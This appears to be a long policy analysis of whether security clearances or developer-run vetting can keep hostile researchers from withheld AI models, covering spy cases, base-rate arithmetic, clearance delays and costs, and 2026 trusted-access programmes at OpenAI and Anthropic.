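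By the FBI's account, Montes had spoken openly against American policy in Central America while she held a clerical job at the Justice Department. Refusing everyone with such opinions would have kept her out, but also many good analysts, since thousands of graduate students shared them in 1984. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996, and a security official interviewed her but found nothing to act on. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, sooner than it had planned, because it feared she would pass on plans for the American response to the September 11 attacks. She received a 25-year sentence.

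Aldrich Ames was loyal, as far as anyone knows, when the CIA first vetted him in the 1960s. In April 1985, short of money after a divorce, he offered to spy for the Soviet Union. Over nine years he betrayed many of the agency's Soviet sources, at least ten of whom were executed, and Moscow paid him more than $2 million. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 1994 inquiry, his superiors knew that he drank heavily and was careless about security, and he bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary. A colleague reported his wealth in 1989. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

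No investigation in the 1960s could have found a motive that arose in 1985. The later failure to catch Ames is harder to excuse. His spending was visible and somebody noticed it, but investigators moved slowly and gave his polygraph results too much weight. A passed test can do harm by making other evidence seem less urgent.

Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and, from 2022, shared hundreds of pages of classified material with friends on Discord, a chat service. No foreign government had recruited him, and he made no money. Prosecutors later said that his school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talking about weapons and making racial threats, and that local police had refused him a firearms card for that reason.

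Teixeira kept showing warning signs after he was cleared. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that members of his unit knew of as many as four occasions when he had looked at intelligence he didn't need or taken notes on it. His supervisors told him to stop. Some of them deliberately did not tell the security officials whose job was to cut off his access, and the inspector general thought a proper report would have shortened the leak by months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

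His unit at least had a duty to report him. An evaluator's colleagues usually work for a different organisation from the developer, may be in another city, and have a strong reason to protect the contract their own access depends on. If a developer wanted warnings from them, it would have to write a duty to report into the agreement and say whom to call. It would also need to give its own staff the same instructions, because they will see more of a visitor's daily conduct than any investigator.

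### What a clearance process would have seen in Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding's case is closer to what AI developers fear. Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), he began looking for jobs in China in May 2022. He also began copying Google's confidential files to a personal account that spring. The files described the chips Google uses to train large AI models and the software that links those chips. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he was in talks in June 2022 to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was running his own Chinese start-up while still working for Google.

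In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show such intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer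 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The clearance system would have rejected Ding at the start because he was not a citizen, whatever his intentions. The same rule would have excluded every other foreign engineer at Google, nearly all of whom stole nothing. A US citizen with the same record would probably have passed in 2019, three years before the thefts began. Even with the whole trial record, Judge Chhabria doubted that Ding had meant to help the Chinese state when he copied the files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* quotes him telling prosecutors that it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from what he did that September or October. An investigator who met Ding in 2019 would have had much less evidence of his intentions.

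A clearance might have helped more after 2022, through the travel checks and the duty to report foreign contacts and outside jobs. But that duty relies on the honesty of the person being checked. Benjamin Bishop, a cleared contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, had to report his foreign contacts but hid the identity of the Chinese student with whom he was having an affair. Ding had not told Google about his companies, and he might well not have told a security officer either.

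Google already had evidence of Ding's thefts in its own logs. According to the March 2024 indictment, the company searched his network activity in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of his own company, and found uploads going back 19 months, to May 2022. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a ruling that called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so they should have been easy to spot. Checking its logs earlier would have helped Google more than any background check on Ding.

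### Why rare spies defeat a screening test

Suppose instead that a developer had a good test for hostile intent and gave it to everyone who applied for access. Whether to trust its results depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are hostile, *c* the share of hostile applicants whom the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless applicants whom it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flagged people who are truly hostile = (*c* × *p*) / (*c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

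The numerator is the hostile people flagged, and the denominator is everyone flagged. When hostile people are rare, *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is almost 1, so harmless people far outnumber hostile ones among those flagged, even if the test seldom flags a harmless person.

Suppose 2,000 researchers, two of them hostile, take a test that flags 80 percent of hostile people and 10 percent of harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.6 of the hostile researchers and about 200 of the harmless ones, so a flagged researcher has less than a 1 percent chance of being hostile. The test also has a 36 percent chance of missing at least one of the two hostile researchers. These figures are invented, but they favor the test.

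Most flags would still be wrong if more of the researchers were hostile. If 20 of the 2,000 were, the test would flag 16 of them along with 198 harmless people, so about one flag in 13 would be right. With only two hostile researchers, cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would help about as much. For half the flags to be correct in that case, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless person in 1,250. It seems unlikely that any test of intentions could do that well.

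Such a test still has some value. One applicant in 1,000 is hostile, compared with about one in 4,500 among those who pass. That is an improvement if the alternative is letting everyone in, but it requires either turning away a tenth of applicants or investigating 200 people further. Further investigation makes more sense. A developer could give flagged researchers query access only, or have them work on its own site, until a second check using different evidence resolved their cases. If that check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 20 harmless people would remain flagged instead of 200. In practice errors tend to repeat, because a researcher with relatives in China and a habit of probing computer systems will look suspicious in both checks.

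The clearance system is bad at this kind of gradual response because its rule on doubt tends to turn any flag that can't be fully explained away into a refusal. Among 2,000 applicants, that rule could keep a couple of hundred harmless people from getting access.

### The polygraph review

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made the same calculation for the polygraph in a 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. After a spy scare, the Department of Energy had begun using polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Many of its scientists objected, and the department asked for a review of the evidence. The committee found 57 studies of reasonable quality. Nearly all dealt with specific incidents, such as a staged theft, about which an examiner can ask precise questions. Security screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know whether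 anything has happened.

The committee concluded that when people untrained in countermeasures are tested about specific incidents, the polygraph separates lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". For screening, it calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was higher than it thought screening was likely to achieve. The agency can set the test's threshold to catch most spies or to rarely flag innocent employees.

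| Setting and result | Spies | Other employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Suspicious: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Lenient: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Lenient: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

At the suspicious setting, the agency must investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, or about one spy for every 200 people who fail. At the lenient setting, one in 20 people who fail is a spy, a ratio an agency could handle, but eight of the ten spies pass. No setting in between is good, because any change that catches more spies also makes more innocent people fail.

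The committee judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". It also worried that agencies that trusted the test too much would relax other precautions, as the CIA arguably did with Ames. The Department of Energy later said it would test about 4,500 people instead of a possible 20,000 or more.

One case in PERSEREC's files counts in the polygraph's favour. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained the agency's recruits, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result led to surveillance and an inquiry into his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. A screening test can help investigators decide where to look, but passing one does not show that someone isn't spying, since Ames and Montes both passed while they were.

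Nobody appears to have measured the catch rate of background investigations, which are the main part of a clearance. Doing so would be very hard, because researchers would need a group of known spies who had been investigated, including those the investigation stopped, and a count of harmless people it refused. PERSEREC has neither, because it studies known offenders, most of whom had already passed an investigation. Researchers can test a polygraph with a mock theft, but they can't create a realistic 30-year personal history for an investigator to check. People who argue that clearances would keep hostile researchers away from AI models, and people who call clearances useless, are therefore both relying on reasoning rather than a measured success rate.

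### Debts, relatives and secrets

Defenders of vetting can reply that catching spies is only part of its purpose. An investigation also uncovers debts, foreign ties and secrets that an adversary could exploit. The agency can then act before an adversary does, for example by asking the person to pay off a loan or by keeping them away from work on a relative's country.

Some of these concerns match the cases. Fischer found that 39 percent of the offenders had foreign relatives, substantially more than among cleared people in general. But in most of those cases the relative had no part in the recruitment, and in a majority the relative was in or from a friendly country. Having foreign relatives is also weak evidence by the arithmetic above. If, say, one harmless cleared person in ten has foreign relatives, then a person who has them has about a four in 1,000 chance of being a spy, up from one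 in 1,000. It would be even weaker evidence among AI researchers, many of whom were born abroad.

Money used to be the leading motive by a wide margin, and spies with money tend to spend it visibly. Half of the 84 people in PERSEREC's older files who spied wholly or mainly for money bought things that seemed beyond their means, including six who bought houses and 14 who bought cars. Money has since become a less common motive. Herbig counts it as a motive for 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 28 percent of those who began after 1990, and 68 percent of the later group received no payment at all. Divided loyalties, which a credit check can't find, come next at 22 percent.

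Blackmail is rarer than the guidelines might suggest. Fischer counts coercion as a motive in seven cases, six of them involving people whom foreign services recruited. For decades agencies treated homosexuality as a reason to refuse a clearance, partly on the theory that gay employees were easy to blackmail, until Executive Order 12968 barred discrimination based on sexual orientation in 1995. Six of Fischer's 148 offenders were known to be gay, and she knew of no case in which that had mattered much. The rule excluded many harmless people for very little benefit, which is a reason to be careful about screening by category.

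Alcohol and drug abuse is a better clue. Fischer reports that over 42 percent of offenders were known to have abused one or the other, but this was more common among those the government stopped before they passed any information than among those who succeeded. The signs that investigators look for seem to work best at finding disorganised spies, who would have been caught anyway.

### Deterrence and checks after entry

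Vetting may also deter hostile people from applying, since they would face a long questionnaire, interviews with former colleagues and a criminal penalty for lying. This effect is plausible and may be the best argument for vetting short-term visitors, but there is next to no evidence of its size, because people who never apply don't appear in any file. The polygraph committee accepted that a test can deter people who believe in it, and lead some to confess, whether or not it is accurate. It found no good measure of either effect.

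The known cases suggest that deterrence has limits. The cleared spies had all been vetted in some form, and most had signed an agreement that spelled out the penalties. Many were also reckless about getting caught. In Fischer's figures, nearly 40 percent of volunteers failed at their first attempt, compared with 7 percent of recruits, and Herbig describes Americans walking into foreign embassies that the FBI was widely known to be watching. But these cases include only people whom deterrence failed to stop, and the careful people who decided against spying may have been far more numerous. Vetting also deters harmless researchers who dislike giving the state their finances and medical history, and a developer would never see them either.

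Continuous vetting addresses the objection that a single check can't predict the next 20 years. If most spies turn after they are cleared, it makes sense to keep checking. Continuous vetting is certainly faster than the old periodic reinvestigations, and officials have publicised cases in which an automated alert turned up a serious criminal matter years before the next reinvestigation was due. These cases are good evidence that the system finds arrests, but there seems to be no public case in which an automated alert first exposed a spy.

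Long spying careers have become rarer, but this is weak evidence that checks after entry work. Herbig reports that 37 percent of spies who began before 1980 spied for five years or more, compared with 26 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 percent of those who began later. The decline started well before continuous vetting was in general use. It is also partly an effect of the set of cases ending in 2015, which excludes, for example, anyone who began spying in 2012 and carried on for ten years.

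The three earlier cases give a rough idea of what the automated checks would pick up. They might have found Ames within a year or two because of his cash and his house. Montes spied out of conviction, not for money, and had no arrests. Teixeira's case actually tested the system, because the Defense Department had finished enrolling its cleared staff in 2021, before he started posting secrets. He acted at a classified workstation and in an online chat group, and the system checks records from neither.

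The same gap would matter more for an AI evaluator. Copying a model's answers in bulk, or using a helpful-only version to plan a break-in, would not lower someone's credit score. A developer that reviewed its own logs every day would be vetting researchers continuously in a way the government's system doesn't attempt, and it could do this as easily for a foreign national or an unaffiliated researcher as for a cleared American.

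## How long clearances take and what they cost: the government's records

The government records how long its background investigations take but doesn't measure how many hostile applicants they catch. For an outside researcher, the wait could matter more than the result, because nearly all applicants pass and a clearance is of little use if it arrives after the developer has replaced the model.

A researcher at an evaluation group would most likely apply for a clearance as a contractor's employee, so the figures for contractors' staff are the most relevant. The latest appear to be those the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) presented in early September 2026 to an advisory committee of officials and cleared companies. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, an initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average: 20 for initiation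 (getting the application form in and accepted), 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. An initial Secret clearance took 197 days: 21 for initiation, 59 for the investigation and 117 for adjudication.

Adjudication takes longest, although the adjudicator only has to evaluate a finished file. Files probably spend much of that time in a queue. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that DCSA finished so many pending investigations that cases piled up with the adjudicators, who by March had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases.

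Waiting times have depended heavily on the backlog. When it reached about 750,000 cases, a Top Secret clearance took about two years, according to opening remarks at a Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) hearing. ExecutiveGov reports that the average wait for a Top Secret clearance fell from 305 days in 2019 to 135 in 2020. It lengthened again between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The number of unfinished investigations at DCSA grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer, so the next reported waits may well be longer.

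### Why other official figures look much better

In 2026 the government also announced its fastest investigations in more than a decade. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that investigations averaged 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret in the first three months of the year. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gave averages of 60 and 40 days for the next three months.

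These averages cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90 percent of cases, a standard Congress set in 2004. They also cover the whole government. Henderson, a retired investigator writing for ClearanceJobs, points out that the council's data include very many military recruits, which makes them a poor guide for contractors. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post by the job board ClearedJobs.Net, gives government-wide averages for the whole process in late 2025. These can be compared with the contractor averages for the same quarter in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

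| What the average covers | Period | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, whole government, fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 60 | 40 |
| Whole process, whole government, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 205 | 92 |
| Whole process, contractors, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 227 | 156 |
| Whole process, contractors, all cases | Presented September 2026 | 243 | 197 |

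Between the last two rows, DCSA began counting the slowest tenth of cases, so the rows do not show that contractors' waits got longer. If the other nine-tenths had taken as long as before, the slowest tenth would have averaged 387 days for Top Secret and 566 for Secret. Averages that long are quite possible, so waits for the other nine-tenths may have lengthened, shortened or stayed the same.

Many AI researchers would probably be among the slowest cases. Henderson says that foreign involvement, money problems, drug use or a criminal record can make a case take much longer than average, so that one applicant waits 90 days and another 300. A researcher with parents abroad and a decade of international conferences should expect to wait longer than 243 days.

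### How far the records can be trusted

In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO checked a sample of the government's clearance statistics against agencies' own case records and found that 36 of the 42 timeliness figures (86 percent) were inaccurate, 14 of them by 20 percent or more. The sample covered seven agencies in one quarter of 2024 and was not random, but most of the errors came from one mistake by DCSA that affected 95 percent of all clearances.

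DCSA dropped the slowest tenth of cases separately for each phase, when it should have dropped the slowest tenth overall and then averaged each phase for the remaining cases. Suppose that ten applicants each need 60 days of investigation and 40 of adjudication, except that one has a 260-day investigation and another a 200-day adjudication. The correct method drops the applicant with the 260-day investigation, who waited longest overall, and gives an average adjudication time of 58 days. DCSA's method drops the 200-day adjudication when averaging that phase and gives 40 days. The mistake made the General Services Administration's average initiation time appear to be 28 days instead of 36. It also made the Defense Department appear to have met a target for contractors that it had missed.

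DCSA made this mistake from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, so times may have improved less in 2020 than reported. The 243-day figure should be free of the error, because DCSA has since corrected its method and the figure averages all cases, with none dropped. But GAO also found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which collects the data, had no adequate process for checking them. Reported times have also tended to leave out the time applicants spent filling in and correcting the form, which could come to 15 days. Officials planned to include that time from fiscal year 2026, but at the committee's March meeting DCSA was still counting from the submission of the form.

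### What an investigation costs and who pays

DCSA charges agencies a standard price for each investigation, and the money goes into a fund that covers its costs. In recent years, it has charged roughly $5,000 to $6,000 for a Top Secret investigation and a few hundred dollars for a Secret one, which relies mainly on records and seldom requires interviews. The Defense Department pays for investigations of contractors' staff, so neither an evaluation group nor a developer would get a bill.

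Top Secret investigations for 2,000 researchers would cost about $11 million, a small sum for the AI industry. They would add about 0.1% to the around two million investigations of all kinds that DCSA carries out each year. The government could afford to vet every serious AI evaluator in the country if it had a legal reason to do so.

Delay costs much more. A researcher paid $200,000 a year earns about $133,000 in 243 days. Few would sit idle the whole time, but a group that hires someone for classified tests can't use them on those tests until the clearance is granted. Even a Top Secret clearance may not be enough, since access to compartmented intelligence requires a further approval with its own queue. An Air Force trial program that cut that queue by 60 to 80 percent recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time, according to ISOO's minutes.

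The computer system used for vetting has been expensive, though AI researchers would add little to the cost. Czyz reported that the Defense Department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors between fiscal years 2017 and 2024, and that it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. It had planned to finish in 2019. The project followed two intrusions in 2015 that exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. Researchers who apply for a clearance disclose their debts, relatives and past mistakes in detail, and this information would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits.

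### Clearing an organisation and building a room

DCSA publishes targets for facility clearances but doesn't appear to publish actual times. In a plan issued in June, DCSA (2026) set a goal of vetting organisations, including their foreign ties, within 14 days in 90 percent of cases and within 30 days in the rest. Any measures needed to contain foreign influence should take another 45 days on average.

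An evaluation group would wait longer than these targets even if DCSA met them. The 14 days start when DCSA receives a complete package, and the group must first find a sponsor and fill in the form on its foreign ties. Industry representatives told the March meeting that a company can take months to answer one question on that form, about agreements with foreign persons. The targets also seem to cover only the organisation, and its key managers need personal clearances too. Universities face a further difficulty because DCSA assesses their structure as if they were commercial companies.

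The government doesn't charge for a facility clearance, but the organisation must pay for its security officer, training and inspections, and taxpayers pay for oversight. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA spent more than $160 million and used more than 470 staff on oversight in fiscal year 2025. They carried out over 4,600 reviews and recorded 815 security violations. Roughly 13,000 companies use the vetting system, so this comes to about $12,000 per company and one review about every three years.

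Most groups could avoid building a secure room by holding a facility clearance and sending their staff to read classified material at an agency or a larger contractor. Congress has also set up a pilot scheme that lets small contractors and universities rent classified computing space. But a group without its own room may get little supervision. In 2019 DCSA set up a central office to oversee firms that see classified material only at other organizations' sites. In all 12 of GAO's focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, participants complained about the office's staffing and its ability to reduce risk.

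A group that wants its own room for the most sensitive intelligence must wait longer for approval, which takes 12 to 18 months at one accrediting organisation. Builders commonly quote several hundred dollars per square foot, so even a small room could cost more than $100,000. Rules for storing less sensitive material have eased, and since January 2026 companies have been able to approve some storage areas themselves. Computers for classified work need separate authorisation, which DCSA grants in 64 days on average. An evaluator who studies an unclassified model without classified test questions doesn't need any of these facilities or approvals.

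### How many people are refused

The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractors' cases, told the March meeting that 98 percent of Defense Department clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure combines first-time denials with revocations, so it doesn't give a separate rate for either.

The 2 percent refusal rate is much lower than the 10 percent rate at which the hypothetical screening test flagged harmless applicants. At that 2 percent rate, about 40 of 2,000 researchers would be refused, so the rule on resolving doubt against the applicant seems less severe in practice than its wording. But employers mostly put forward people they expect to pass, and non-citizens normally cannot apply. AI researchers who are citizens are also more likely than most applicants to have close ties abroad, so their refusal rate might be higher.

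Some of the government's reasons for refusal are wrong. Before it refuses a clearance to a contractor's employee, it must send a formal statement of its reasons, and the hearings office reviews each statement. Over a year the office reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90, about one in 11, as factually or legally inaccurate. No developer's access scheme is known to have a comparable check.

### The load of continuous vetting

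DCSA's continuous vetting covers about 984,000 contractor employees, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. Adding a few thousand AI researchers would be easy, but resolving the alerts is difficult because someone has to find out whether an arrest or a debt is real and whether it matters. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the number of alert cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

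An unresolved alert can delay a person even if it turns out to be insignificant. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that open alerts have delayed employees' moves to new positions and programmes, and that companies want DCSA to tell them how long a case should take. The Department of Homeland Security publishes averages for its own components, which ranged from 15 to 71 days in the slides for the March meeting. In three components the average was more than seven weeks, which is longer than a six-week visit to a developer.

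### Fable 5 and the calendar

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026. A researcher who applied for a Top Secret clearance that day and waited the average 243 days would receive it on February 7, 2027, three months after Anthropic released the model's successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026. A Secret clearance would come through on December 23, 2026, also after the successor's release.

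The clearance process is even less suited to testing before release. Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to have early access to a model for up to 30 days. A 30-day period ending on the day Fable 5 launched would have begun on May 10. To be cleared by then, the average Top Secret applicant would have had to apply by September 9, 2025, nine months before the launch.

Faster processing would solve only part of this problem. If DCSA had met the Performance Accountability Council's 75-day target for the whole Top Secret process, the researcher would have been cleared on August 23 and had 11 weeks with Fable 5 before its successor appeared. But 75 days is more than twice as long as the early look.

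These dates are a strong argument against vetting people for one model at a time, but a weaker one against clearances in general, because a clearance can outlast the model that prompted it. The researcher whose clearance came too late for Fable 5 would be cleared in time for any model Anthropic released in the spring of 2027, provided that a sponsor still had classified work for them.

### Ways to shorten the wait

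The obvious remedy is to clear a standing pool of evaluators in advance. At $5,500 each, Top Secret investigations for 500 people would cost under $3 million, and the government could call on them within days. The main obstacle is the ban on stockpiling clearances, so members of the pool would need real classified duties. The reserve of outside AI talent that the White House ordered in June might provide such duties. The pool would also have to be chosen before anyone knew which dangers the next model would raise. If a model were unexpectedly good at designing toxins, for example, the best person to test it might not be in the pool.

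Recruiting people who are already cleared is faster still. Within the Defense Department, DCSA takes up to two days to approve a vetted person's move to a new organisation at the same or a lower clearance level. This would work well for testing models' hacking abilities, because many cleared people work in cybersecurity. It would help much less with studying deception or a model's internals, because few experts in those fields have ever needed a clearance.

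The council estimates that about 80 percent of people undergoing vetting can start work before it ends, on a preliminary decision based on the form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks. The average wait for that decision in early 2026 was 23 days for high-risk jobs and 8 for moderate-risk ones, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. A preliminary decision lets someone start a job, but a contractor's employee who needs to see secrets before vetting ends must get an interim clearance. DCSA doesn't publish how many applicants receive interim clearances or how long they take.

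An interim clearance could shorten the wait enough to fit a 30-day test. But an interim Secret clearance does not cover nuclear weapons data, one of the few kinds of classified material that evaluators clearly need. Interim clearances also come before the interviews and most of the investigation, so they provide little protection against a visitor with hostile intentions and a clean record. Applicants with foreign relatives or a complicated history are the least likely to get one, and they also wait longest for a final decision.

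DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. A speedup seems plausible for tasks such as matching records and spotting gaps in a form. Some agencies already use software to approve Secret-level cases with no issues or only minor ones.

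But speeding up parts of the investigation wouldn't shorten the wait enough. Even if AI had eliminated the 97-day investigation, the average Top Secret applicant would still have waited 146 days for initiation and adjudication. On that schedule, someone who applied when Fable 5 launched would have been cleared on November 2, a week before Fable 5.2 came out. To shorten the wait much further, DCSA would have to speed up adjudication, and it has promised in its plan that people "will own every trust decision". AI could shorten the adjudicators' queue by handling simple cases, but a person would still have to consider the hard ones, such as a researcher with family in Beijing and a history of breaking into computer systems.

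## How access to withheld models was granted in 2026

AI developers have days or weeks to decide who may use a new model, while the average contractor waits 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic instead ran trusted-access programmes, in which the developer checks applicants itself and gives those it accepts a withheld model or a less restricted version of a public one. From June the US government also had a say in who was accepted. The companies built the programmes mainly for people who want to use a model for tasks such as repairing software or designing drugs. The programmes are less suited to people who want to study the model itself.

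### OpenAI's programme for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5. It reasoned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer repairing software or from someone planning an attack, and that filters that stop the attacker also hinder the programmer. OpenAI would therefore relax the filters for people who proved their identity and offer its most permissive models by invitation. In April it began giving one such model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

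By late November the programme had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue makes some models less likely to refuse everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking a patch. Red does the same for the newest models and adds specialised hacking models, for advanced tests that a system's owner has authorised. OpenAI says individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to business and enterprise customers. To use the newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, a customer needs further approval and must connect from internet addresses it has registered with OpenAI.

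An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that the right person is there. Most of these requirements protect the account. The key stops someone with a stolen password from logging in, but a hostile researcher can buy one as easily as anyone else. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, though it doesn't explain how it weighs them. Organisations describe their security work and what they plan to do. In *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organisations, OpenAI says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and relies on its other safeguards to address the rest.

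Approved users get only query access with fewer refusals, and they may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test. This suits someone who looks for bugs in other companies' software with those companies' consent. An evaluation group that wants to measure how much the model would help a criminal hacker could perhaps get access through Red, which covers "controlled vulnerability research". A professor who studies whether the model deceives its users would gain little from either tier, because the refusals that Daybreak relaxes are unrelated to deception.

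### The access that disappeared in August

On August 19, people who had passed OpenAI's checks reported losing their access. One wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that they had passed on August 11 and lost the Blue tier eight days later. Another wrote that they had used the programme for more than a month and lost access without warning. According to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary of the coverage, five researchers told the news site TechCrunch that they had also lost access. OpenAI told one of them that "this was an issue on our end".

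On the forum, OpenAI blamed a technical issue that had affected a limited set of users and asked them to verify themselves again. Several then failed, including one who failed three times and could no longer start the process. Another reported that support staff had confirmed the original error but could not restore the earlier approval or change the new refusal. Under OpenAI's published rules, support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

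It is not entirely clear what went wrong. OpenAI's help pages give a slightly different account, in which the company fixed a fault in its verification process "and removed access from affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts". This could mean that the original approvals were faulty and that OpenAI cancelled them deliberately once it noticed. In that case, the first check should have refused some of the people who failed the second. Or the second check was broken, as some users on the forum believed. It is hard to tell which is right, because the only evidence comes from OpenAI and a self-selected group of people it had locked out. OpenAI paused some model training over security worries in the same week, but SentiSense concluded that the two decisions were probably separate.

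Whatever the cause, a researcher halfway through a study lost access to the model overnight, and support staff had no authority to restore it.

### Biology is for institutions

OpenAI has stricter rules for biology because it worries that its models could help with weapons. It offers three access routes, none of which an individual can use alone. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations use its general models for biological work. The third route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for drug discovery and related research. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), access began in April with qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations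 worldwide in September.

According to OpenAI's *Request access* form, applicants for GPT-Rosalind must pass a check of their government identity documents. For the general models, applicants must prove their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the institution to confirm that it has ways to report misconduct, a named person who watches for insider threats, and controls on insiders that include background checks "where appropriate". The institution must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

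This resembles a facility clearance on a small scale. OpenAI relies on the biologist's employer to have investigated the biologist, rather than doing so itself, and holds the employer responsible if something goes wrong. But a cleared contractor must let government inspectors in, while OpenAI's applicants mostly vouch for themselves and supply documents when asked. A university can do that without much trouble. A two-person group that tests whether models give dangerous biological advice might have a legitimate purpose, since OpenAI lists biosecurity among the approved uses, but it would have more difficulty because one of its two members would have to serve as the insider-threat lead.

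### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first chose for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a small group of partners. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in credits for the work. On June 2 it added 150 more, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new groups but said they included companies and nonprofits that produce widely used code.

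Anthropic limited access to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers had a model as good. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* it promised to reach many more organisations through its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had covered less capable models. It had done so by late November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's strongest model for security and biology, Mythos 5.2, is now open to vetted organisations that apply through that programme or a similar one for the life sciences. By default the company keeps users' conversations for 30 days to look for misuse.

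Anthropic aims to decide on an application, or ask for more information, within seven business days, and puts each applicant in the highest tier they qualify for. Independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and people who hunt bugs for rewards can apply as individuals. Organisations with business accounts can apply for any of the three tiers, while Anthropic offers holders of its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions the Defense Access tier. Because the company describes the users of Mythos 5.2 as organisations, a lone researcher can probably expect fewer interruptions on the less capable models but may not get access to the strongest one.

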